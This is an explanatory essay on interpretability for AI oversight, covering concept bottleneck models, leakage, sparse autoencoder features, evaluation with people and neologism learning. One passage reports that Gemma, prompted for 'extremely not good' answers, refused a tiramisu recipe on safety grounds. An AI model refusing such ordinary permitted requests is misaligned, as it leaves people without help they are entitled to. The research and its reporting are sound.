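# Whether interpretability output must use the overseer's own concepts to help oversight

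## Overseers, explanations and concepts: what the question asks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, so nobody writes the rules they end up following. Interpretability methods produce descriptions of what happens inside such a network. The overseer who uses these descriptions, whether a person or a program, may have different concepts from the network's. People disagree about whether a description must use the overseer's own concepts to be helpful.

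Suppose a model that identifies birds from photographs names the wrong species for a bird with a plainly striped chest. One interpretability tool gives the explanation "striped chest: absent"; another gives "feature 4,112: active". Anyone who can see the photograph can check the first explanation and find it false, which suggests that the model missed the stripes. If the model is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts its answer from those alone, they can also change "absent" to "present" and have the model answer again.

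Nobody can tell by looking at a photograph whether feature 4,112 should be active, but a person can look for what other photographs that activate it have in common, or turn the feature down and see whether the model's answer changes. They can also count how often the feature is active in the model's right and wrong answers. If it is active in most of the wrong ones and few of the right ones, it can serve as an alarm even if nobody knows what it represents.

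How much a label helps also depends on the reader. The label "Atypical pigment network: present", from a model that classifies skin lesions, is informative to a dermatologist but means about as little to most patients as a feature number. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) includes the user in its definition of interpretability. A model is interpretable to a user if, when its input is translated into the user's terms and the user reasons from that to an answer, the answer always matches a translation of the model's own. The same model can therefore be interpretable to some users and not others, or only on some inputs.

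### Overseers and what they have to do

An overseer is whoever checks a model and can act on what they find, whether a domain expert, a lay user with an app, a safety researcher or another AI. Overseers have four tasks. The first is deciding when to rely on the model, which they do case by case, as when a dermatologist sees the model's answer and must accept or overrule it. The second is detecting faults, which means establishing that the model does something it should not. This may take thousands of cases if the behaviour is rare. The third is diagnosing a fault by finding its cause in the network or the data. The fourth is correcting the fault without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

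A common fault is relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a good reason for it. If nearly every duck in the training photographs is on water, a model can score well by treating water as evidence of a duck, but it will have trouble recognizing a duck on a lawn. Medical models have the same problem. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, examined the internals of a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports and found several confounding factors behind its decisions, along with features that matched the regions of clinical interest.

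An overseer can detect the duck fault without an explanation by measuring accuracy on lawn photographs, but only if they think of lawns. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanations comes from this kind of incompleteness, because nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail at a complex task. They see no need for explanations where the problem is well studied or errors have no serious consequences, and give sorting mail by postal code as one example. The concept "water" starts to matter in diagnosis, because someone has to think of it. An explanation could therefore help a lot with diagnosis and add nothing to detection, so evidence about one of the four tasks does not automatically apply to the others.

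### Concepts, directions and numbered features

A concept is a category that a person or model uses to sort cases, such as "striped chest", "malignant" or "this is a test". In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) add that a concept should be useful for some task and contain nothing superfluous. A person who has grasped "beak", for example, can use it to pick out birds. A concept does not need a word. Two parties share a concept if they sort the same cases the same way, which is why Barbiero and colleagues count "red" to "rubrum" as a sound translation. Two parties who use the same word but sort cases differently do not share a concept.

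A neural network represents its input internally as numbers, not words. Each layer computes a list of these numbers, the activation. The bird experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used a vision model that divides a photograph into patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch at the layer they studied. With those numbers as coordinates, each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. How far an activation points along a direction is a single number that can track a concept, for example by being high for striped things and low for plain ones.

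Researchers can find a direction by starting from a human word. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how this works in TCAV. Researchers collect pictures that people call striped, run them through the network, and derive the vector that represents them. They can then test whether the network's prediction of "zebra" is sensitive to that vector. Probes, small classifiers that read a named concept from activations, also start from a word. Schut and colleagues assume that concepts lie along directions. They call this a strong assumption, though one with a surprising amount of support, and accept that they may miss concepts the network stores in some other form.

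Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the other end, with no list of concepts. An SAE is a separate network that learns to split activations into many rarely active features. Write x for an activation. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(Ax + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation as

x̂ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z) small. The squared distance penalises poor rebuilding. S(z), the sum of the entries of z, penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The result is a long list z, mostly zeros. Each entry is a feature with its own direction, a column of D. Stevens and colleagues split their 768 numbers into 24,576 features. "Feature 4,112: active" means that the 4,112th entry of z is above zero.

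An overseer can use the same arithmetic to suppress a feature by shrinking its entry in z and adding the resulting change, along the feature's direction, to the original activation. Stevens and colleagues did this with a photograph of a blue jay. They looked at the images that most strongly activated one of the photograph's features, which suggested the name "blue feathers". When they suppressed that feature, the model's answer changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is good evidence for the name, though it comes from a single hand-picked example.

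People or other models guess such names after training. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a medical vision-language model described a feature after seeing five dissimilar images from the twenty that most activated it. These guesses can easily be wrong. Stevens and colleagues found a feature that was active on pictures of Brazil, but the images that most activated it in a large general collection showed lamps. Features may also not match human concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "striped belly", which an SAE may split into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly region. Neither feature alone matches the human concept.

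In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave an AI evaluator a written description of a feature and two similar bird photographs, and asked which photograph activated the feature more. It was right 59 to 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When it saw images with high and low activation instead of the description, plus reconstructions showing what changes when the feature goes up or down, it was right 69 to 75 percent of the time. Most of the gain came from the contrasting examples. The evaluator was a language model, so a birdwatcher might score differently with the same material, but the results suggest that many of these features have no short description that captures them. "Striped chest" and "feature 4,112" could be two labels for the same direction, but using "striped chest" also implies that the feature sorts photographs the way people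 sort them by their stripes, which can be false.

### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws two overlapping circles, H for what humans have concepts for and M for what machines have concepts for. The circles overlap even when the machine has never seen how humans do the task. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet AIhub reports that Kim and her collaborators found human chess concepts in its network, such as putting the opponent in check.

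In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) says the human-only region includes values that people care about but machines have no vocabulary to express. She illustrates this gap with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that is never romantic and grows only with time, which she could not explain to an outsider without explaining a lot of Korean culture. The bird classifier is a more ordinary example, because its training need not have taught it the category "endangered".

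Kim's standard example for the machine-only region is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator called the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game. Kim says Go players can perhaps explain that one move in retrospect, but they do not know how to generalise it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap between H and M will turn out to differ on close inspection. A "sentiment neuron" in a language model tracks something like sentiment, but the familiar word makes it easy to forget that the match is only approximate. H can also grow as people learn concepts that only machines had. Schut and colleagues showed four top grandmasters moves that AlphaZero had chosen, and the grandmasters then got better at finding such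 moves in new positions. Some of M may still stay out of reach. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "alien concepts" for those that matter to the model's computation and cannot be put into human terms. They hope that there are few or none, but call this a conjecture and offer no argument for it.

They also warn against treating SAE features as a view of M free of human assumptions. Using an SAE assumes that the network's concepts are rarely active and are represented as directions. "Feature 4,112" is therefore partly the toolmaker's category, and "the model's own concepts" is a less precise phrase than it sounds. H also varies, since a dermatologist, a patient and an AI overseer each have a different set of concepts.

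### True, understandable, useful

People call an explanation "good" for at least three separate reasons: it is faithful to the model, its reader can understand it, or it helps with a task. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, says a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated, and criticizes current methods for focusing mostly on faithfulness.

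Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. In the duck example, if every bird with webbed feet in the test photographs is also on water, "the model looks for webbed feet" predicts every answer correctly even though the model is actually looking for water. That explanation might be good enough for an overseer deciding whether to rely on the model for similar photographs, but it would lead one trying to repair the model to look in the wrong place.

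An explanation can be easy to read and have little to do with the model. Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. In a Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) describes how she and her colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, so that its predictions became random, and got maps virtually indistinguishable from the originals. An explanation can also be perfectly true to the model but unreadable, as a full list of its weights would be. Usefulness requires less than one might expect, as the alarm built on feature 4,112 showed. Kim was willing to accept even a somewhat wrong tool if properly controlled tests had shown that it helped people with the end task, for example by letting doctors work more efficiently.

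In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) keep measures of end-task performance but also value human understanding for its own sake, because they fear people will otherwise fall behind AI systems. For someone with this view, an alarm that works but teaches people nothing is not enough.

### Ways of testing an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the tests by who takes part and what they do. Their application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the explanation improves their work, for instance by helping them catch more errors. They also want this improvement compared with how much explanations written by other humans would have helped, which is a demanding baseline.

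Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper because it uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would change the output. They might only choose which of two explanations seems better. These tasks measure different things, and preferring one explanation to another doesn't show that a participant can predict the model.

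Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, only a score that stands in for them, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the score tracks something people benefit from. Gu's test with an AI evaluator belongs at this level, as does the method of Klotz and colleagues, who score SAE features by how well they match attributes that human annotators had already marked. (If the overseer on the job is itself an AI, a trial with that AI on its actual task is closer in spirit to the application-grounded kind.)

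Experiments with people are rare in explainable AI research. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested human evaluation, and 128 of those, 0.7 percent of the total, reported a study with people. A keyword search will miss some studies, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7 percent. Claims that a method is "interpretable" therefore rest mostly on automatic scores and researchers' own impressions.

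There are three competing views of what an overseer needs from an explanation. The first is that it must use the overseer's own concepts, because overseers can check and correct only what they can compare with their own knowledge of the case. The second is that overseers should learn the model's concepts, because translating them into familiar words drops or distorts whatever the overseer's concepts don't cover. The third is that it doesn't matter whose concepts an explanation uses, only how much better an overseer does a given task with it than without it (its uplift).

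## The view that explanations should use the overseer's concepts

One argument for using the overseer's own concepts is that she can check explanations that use them. She can check "striped chest" against a photograph, but not "feature 4,112". *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in melanoma detection, where clinicians hesitate to use accurate models because they cannot check how the models reach their predictions. If a model labels a lesion as having streaks and bases its prediction on that label, a clinician can check whether the lesion has streaks and whether the label raised the predicted risk, as it should.

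Shared concepts also let overseers tell a model what they know. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. She could hardly convey this by changing pixels.

In some tasks the overseer's concepts define the right answer. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis by features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A model might instead rely on a spurious correlate, such as the make of the X-ray machine if one hospital sees most of the severe cases. A radiologist who knows which features the model used can tell whether it graded by the right ones.

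Overseers also have to answer for decisions. Suppose an official uses a model to process benefit claims and refuses one because the form lists no income for March. The applicant can dispute this by producing a payslip, and the official can then reverse the decision. If the only reason on record is that feature 4,112 was active, the applicant has nothing to dispute and the official has nothing to defend. On this argument, an explanation that improves decisions on average is still not good enough, because each person affected deserves a reason they can contest. (The applicant has to understand the reason too, so the official's concepts may not be enough.)

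Article 14 of the EU's AI Act supports part of this argument. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can "correctly interpret" the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not specify whose concepts they should use, so a company could presumably also comply by training overseers to read unfamiliar output. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

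An explanation can use the overseer's words and still leave out what the model did. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, explain a classifier's answers about bees with rules that experts wrote. Under one rule, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but does not have a fuzzy body or dense hair on those legs. Their program picks the rule that best fits the classifier's answer and the outputs of separate concept predictors. They say that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process. An entomologist can use the rule to check the answer, since a fuzzy body would show that the bee is something else. But disputing the rule does not affect whatever the classifier relied on. Disputing an explanation can do that only if its concepts are part of the model's computation.

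### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a concept predictor g turns an input x into a list of concept values, c = g(x), and a label predictor f turns those values into an answer, y = f(c). The input can affect the answer only through c.

Suppose a CBM estimates the probability that a photograph shows a certain species of bird, using "striped chest" (c₁) and "hooked beak" (c₂). Its label predictor is

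y = σ(3c₁ + c₂ − 2.5)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The bird has a striped chest, but g misses the stripes and gives c = (0.1, 0.9). The sum in the brackets is 0.3 + 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.3, so y is about 0.21. An overseer who can see the stripes sets c₁ to 1. The sum becomes 3 + 0.9 − 2.5 = 1.4, and y rises to about 0.80. This is an intervention. If she had raised c₂ from 0.9 to 1 instead, y would have risen only to 0.23, because the model gives the beak a third of the weight it gives the stripes. She can see those weights too, and may disagree with them.

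An intervention changes the answer for one photograph but leaves g as it was, so the model may miss the stripes again on the next one. (Removing a concept from f would change later answers as well.) Evidence about interventions is therefore mostly relevant to decisions about single cases and has little bearing on how to repair the model. The new answer also shows how the model's prediction depends on a concept, not what would happen if someone changed that concept in the world. If swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it, setting "swelling" to absent may lower the predicted severity, but treating the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

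To train a CBM, researchers need examples with both the right answer and a label for every concept. They can train the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the input, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), which is the error in the answer plus λ times the errors in the concepts. A small λ puts the answer first.

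Researchers had built models of this kind for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that using modern networks could close most of the gap. On 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3, the sequential and joint CBMs had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, the joint CBM got 19.9 percent wrong and the other two CBMs about 24 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network.

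Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concept values with the true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent CBM did slightly worse than the others, but it did best with all ten concepts corrected. One joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true values, an early sign that interventions don't always help.

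These corrections all came from a program that looked up the recorded labels, not from radiologists or birdwatchers. Koh and colleagues had also set the bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was. They call the bird results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary. A real overseer also has to decide which concepts are worth checking. The results show how much a CBM can gain from correct information, but only studies of people using CBMs can show how much of that gain overseers achieve.

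Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model against a spurious correlation. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, such as forest paths for one cuckoo, and swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the test photographs, and the joint CBM misclassified 48.2 percent. A concept such as "black wings" applies to many species, so it appears against many backgrounds, and the background is less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

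### Interventions in 2026

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a CBM that scores images and class names on the same list of concepts and picks the class that best matches the image. Raising the values of the concepts labelled as present in each test image increased accuracy from 81.74 to 87.06 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.46 to 83.16 percent on CUB. On CUB, the edits fixed 61 percent of the wrong answers but spoiled 10 percent of the right ones, and stronger edits spoiled more.

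Shi and colleagues tested whether raising a few numbers would improve a model's answers whatever those numbers stood for. They shuffled the concept labels, so that each image got the same number of edits but to the wrong concepts. Accuracy fell to 81.08 percent on ImageNet and 53.54 percent on CUB, so the gain depended on editing the right concepts.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The training labels came from an object detector, and for each image Shi and colleagues used it to check only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, the edits could raise only concepts that fit the right answer, which would partly reveal that answer. Shuffling would remove this hint too, so the control cannot rule out that the hint produced some of the gain. An overseer who marks whatever she sees in the photograph might gain less.

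Skirzyński and colleagues argue that researchers know too little about the data they use to test CBMs. CUB appears in 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed, and its concept labels are noisy and incomplete. They therefore generated their own data, pictures of two kinds of cartoon robot called Glorps and Drents. They know the rule that determines each robot's kind from features such as foot shape, but the model isn't given it. An ordinary network identified 88 percent of the robots correctly. A CBM trained on exactly the concepts in the rule started at 84.5 percent and reached 92.0 percent with perfect corrections. One correction per robot raised its accuracy to 91.8 percent.

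Corrections helped less when the overseer was less reliable. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.6 percent when this expert could correct at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0 percent with no limit, because the extra corrections introduced more mistakes. Across these tests, the simulated expert achieved 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, while a language model that was also right about 80 percent of the time achieved 11 percent. The language model's mistakes were mostly about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An AI overseer can therefore be about as accurate as a person on average and still correct concepts much less effectively.

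In practice, nobody gives researchers the right list of concepts. In another test, the CBM used the concepts that annotators would write down after seeing a sample of robots with only six of the ten foot shapes. Even with every concept corrected, its accuracy was 85.7 percent, lower than the ordinary network's. It classified 92 percent of the robots with familiar feet correctly and 77 percent of the others. An overseer could see the unfamiliar feet, but the model had no concept for them that she could correct. Three newer designs that pass extra information from the image to the label predictor did not beat the ordinary network either.

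Overseers can also build their beliefs into f, for example by forbidding a weight that seems wrong to them. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with the concept of knees. The true weight on knees was negative, but an expert might reasonably rule out a negative weight because both kinds of robot can have knees and the model could not detect them. The restricted model was more accurate before corrections because it ignored a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. An expert who looked only at accuracy before corrections would have kept the restriction.

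CBMs showed their clearest advantage in a test of when to rely on a model. The model had to judge whether Sudoku boards were valid and pass uncertain ones to a person, so that it was right on 99 percent of those it kept. The CBM had 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. With legible images, it handled about 80 percent of the boards itself, compared with under 3 percent for the ordinary network. Nobody had to read the concepts to get this result. Skirzyński and colleagues think the CBM did well because it learned to detect each condition separately from the rule that combines them. They expect the same advantage in document checks, where many conditions must also hold at once, but not in every task.

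They also point out that some software built on language models already works like a CBM. A developer writes fixed questions, the language model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action.

### Leakage

A concept bottleneck model's (CBM's) answer should depend on whether its concepts are present. But the concept predictor, g, usually gives the label predictor, f, a number such as 0.93 instead of a yes or no. This number can carry information that the concept's name does not cover, which is called leakage.

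Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain leakage with a model that tells cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts should be useless. But the concept predictor, g, receives the whole image, so it can make "fur" slightly more likely than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The label predictor then only has to compare the two numbers. Joint training encourages this because the small shifts greatly improve the label predictions and barely reduce the accuracy of the concepts.

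An invented example shows how an intervention can then go wrong. Suppose g gives fur 0.95 and tail 0.90 for cats, and fur 0.90 and tail 0.95 for dogs. The label predictor computes the probability of a cat as σ(60 × (fur − tail)), which is about 0.95 for cats and 0.05 for dogs. An overseer sees that a dog in a photograph has fur and correctly sets "fur" to 1. This changes fur − tail from −0.05 to 0.05, which raises the computed probability of a cat to about 0.95. If she also sets "tail" to 1, the difference is zero and the probability is 0.5.

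Leakage can occur even when g learns the concepts without any knowledge of the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) sequentially trained a CBM to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed all the fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like one, and a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The two probabilities thus describe the digit's shape, which f can use to tell odd from even.

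This makes explanations misleading even if nobody intervenes. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from "increased tremors". The model's tremor score could predict the disease well because it carries information about something other than tremors, and a doctor may then conclude that tremors themselves predict the disease well.

Leakage gets worse when important concepts are missing from the list. CBMs are built on the assumption that the concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the answer, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as what happens when this assumption fails. Mahinpei and colleagues made a task whose answer depends on three unrelated yes-or-no facts, and gave a CBM concepts for only two of them. A model given only those two facts can score 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is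 perfect. The jointly trained CBM scored 0.999 because its two concept values also carried the third fact.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce leakage. Independent training helps because f learns only from the true concept labels, not from g's graded predictions. "Hard" concepts go further by passing only yes-or-no values to f. Both methods reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues therefore add unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns itself. They also have g predict concepts one after another, so that it can learn, for example, that an animal with fur does not have scales. They report that with these changes hard CBMs match the accuracy of leaky ones and respond much better to interventions. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, keep the graded values but compute them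 with Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. They report that the results contain no leaked information.

Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that any such remedy is complete. When they gave a jointly trained model an unnamed slot for the missing fact, the slot did not reliably capture it, and the named concepts still carried information about one another. Even concepts limited to yes or no leaked information when there were enough of them, including random ones with no meaning. They do think leakage can be useful as a sign that the list of concepts probably needs work. If a model does better with finer values than with yes or no, an expert can look for what is missing from the list.

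Havasi and colleagues turn this idea into a score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The score is 1 if the concepts reveal everything about the answer that the concepts and the input reveal together, and 0 if they reveal nothing.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody knows in advance which concepts will matter. If the list is incomplete, a CBM without leakage will be inaccurate, and people will not use it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. First, whatever the model passes to f besides the concepts, called R, should contain everything the input reveals about the answer beyond what the concepts reveal, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Second, the information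 about each concept should be in the part of f's input that an intervention changes, so that f responds properly when an overseer corrects that concept.

The proposed training method penalises the usual errors and also wrong answers that the model gives after receiving the true value of every concept. This trains f on corrected concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM with almost no leakage identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A CBM with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the extra penalty, identified 73.3 percent. It predicted the 22 concepts almost equally well and responded better to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs to f for each species, and the two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Without the extra penalty, they shared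 only 2.0. Two copies of the first model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

Leakage therefore need not ruin interventions, though Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that it can. Some leaky models hardly responded to corrections on the same 22 concepts until their training included the penalty. The corrections again came from recorded labels, not people.

The defence is weaker when an overseer wants to contest a model's reasons. Much of the accurate model's 26-point lead comes from 500 numbers that no overseer can read. Comparing the five largest weights does not show how much these numbers matter, because hundreds of small weights can add up. If some of the numbers respond to the water behind a duck, an overseer can find every named concept correct and never learn that the water determined the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry,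 but regards them as a problem with neural networks in general.

Espinosa Zarlenga also replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a non-leaky model with the same incomplete list of concepts explains no more. The second claim seems hasty, because if a model passes on only yes or no for each named concept, its answers follow from those concepts alone, and an overseer can trace even wrong answers back to them. Someone who wants good answers and a way to correct them has reason to prefer the leaky model, while someone who must defend each answer to the person it affects may prefer the non-leaky one.

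### Concept labels from other models

Experts rarely have time to label thousands of images with dozens of concepts each. Many recent CBMs therefore get their labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text. Some of these models score how well a phrase such as "black wings" fits a picture, and others answer questions about it. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human labels. They used the same list of concepts for both, so any difference came from the labelling.

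The quality of the labels varied widely between datasets. On CUB, the best labeller, Grounding DINO, was correct for 97 percent of the concepts it marked as present and found 90 percent of the concepts that were present. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeller managed under 70 percent on both measures. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, the best overall managed about 30 percent. These pictures involved concepts like "red", which the models can surely recognise, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures' unusual style caused the errors. They tested fairly small models, and larger ones may label better.

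CBMs trained on poor labels often still gave good answers. One design, the label-free CBM, was tested on detecting whether a picture of shapes contained a red pill. Its answers scored 0.96 out of 1, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on the correct labels. But its concepts scored only 0.57, compared with 0.99 for the other CBM. An overseer who judged the label-free CBM only by its answers would not know that its explanations were unreliable.

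Correcting such a model can make it less accurate. In the robot test, Skirzyński and colleagues trained a label-free CBM on machine-made labels. Perfect corrections to all its concepts reduced its accuracy from 71.9 percent to 53.6 percent, little better than chance. To find out why, they "corrected" the model with its own answers, rounding each concept value to yes or no. This changed no judgement about any concept, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The model had been relying on information in the unrounded values, which any intervention removed. They saw the same kind of drop on two real datasets.

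A small number of expert labels can repair much of the damage that machine-made labels do to the concepts. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), Debole, Passerini and colleagues collected expert labels for 340 images per dataset and used a statistical model to extend them to similar images. This helped most with photographs of skin lesions. CBMs with machine-made labels scored between 0.50 and 0.57 at recognising the types of lesion, where 0.5 is guessing. With the 340 labelled images, the score rose to between 0.88 and 0.92, about as good as a CBM for which experts had labelled every training image.

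Even with this method, the concept values on the celebrity photographs carried more information about one another than those of a fully labelled CBM. The method scored 0.40 to 0.43 on a measure of how well a model keeps concepts apart, while the fully labelled CBM scored 0.75. An overseer could trust the individual concepts more than before, but changing one might still remove information about another.

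## The view that overseers should learn the model's concepts

The people who write a concept bottleneck model's list of concepts may leave out some that matter, as with the cartoon robots' unfamiliar feet. Some researchers think overseers should extend their own list by learning the categories that models already use.

Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper on vocabulary that overseers should learn the model's concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world differently, so a model's notion of high-quality code differs somewhat from a programmer's. They therefore treat interpretability as a problem of communication between two parties with different concepts. Kim, one of the three co-authors, had already called for a language for communicating with AI systems in the 2022 talk that AIhub summarised.

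Familiar labels can hide such differences, as with the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues blame confirmation bias, since researchers like finding human-like things in networks. They doubt that anyone has found the human concept of safety in a model, because if anyone had, safety teams at leading AI companies would presumably be using it. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, at least reminds readers that they don't yet know what the label covers.

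They also want new words to have a useful level of detail. A network's weights describe it exactly but are too detailed to think with, and a benchmark score leaves out how the model reached its answers. Words that last, such as "doomscroll", apply to many situations but still exclude most. Such words also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

To someone who hasn't learned it, a new word like "sentiment-M" is about as informative as "feature 4,112". Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and say that a new word should name something just beyond what the learner already understands, so that a little guidance is enough to teach it.

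### How a model learns a new word

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word w, Hewitt and colleagues add one embedding, E_w, and freeze everything else in the model. They then write prompts x that contain the word, such as "Give me a w answer". Each prompt comes with a chosen response y_c, which fits the concept, and a rejected response y_r, which doesn't. Training solves

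min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L is low if the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

Researchers tested new words with Gemma, a small model from Google. The first word was for length. The original model never complied on the test questions when asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. When the new word replaced "ensure" in the request, many more answers were long enough.

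Hewitt and colleagues trained a second word, for diversity, on requests for a response different from the previous ones. They tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69 percent of the time, but Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so without the word it had only about a 20 percent chance even with 100 tries. The word raised this chance a lot.

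To train the third word, "good", they had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question and used the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely good" answers with this word, Gemma wrote effusively and scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for "extremely not good" answers, it scored them 3.2 on average, and one was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. The training data contained no negations, so Gemma had combined the new word with ordinary grammar.

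Only this third word conveys a concept from the model to people. It showed them that Gemma favours rich language and disfavours refusals, a modest finding that is easy to state in plain English. The other two words let people tell Gemma what they want, which could help an overseer correct a model's behaviour but does little to explain how the model works.

### Asking models what the new words mean

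In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a newer Gemma model on words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On 100 new questions, the words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

They then asked the model what the words meant. Nothing in the training had described them, but Gemma wrote that responses matching the word for wrong answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Since a model can easily make up such a description, they replaced each word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the description produced the same behaviour, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

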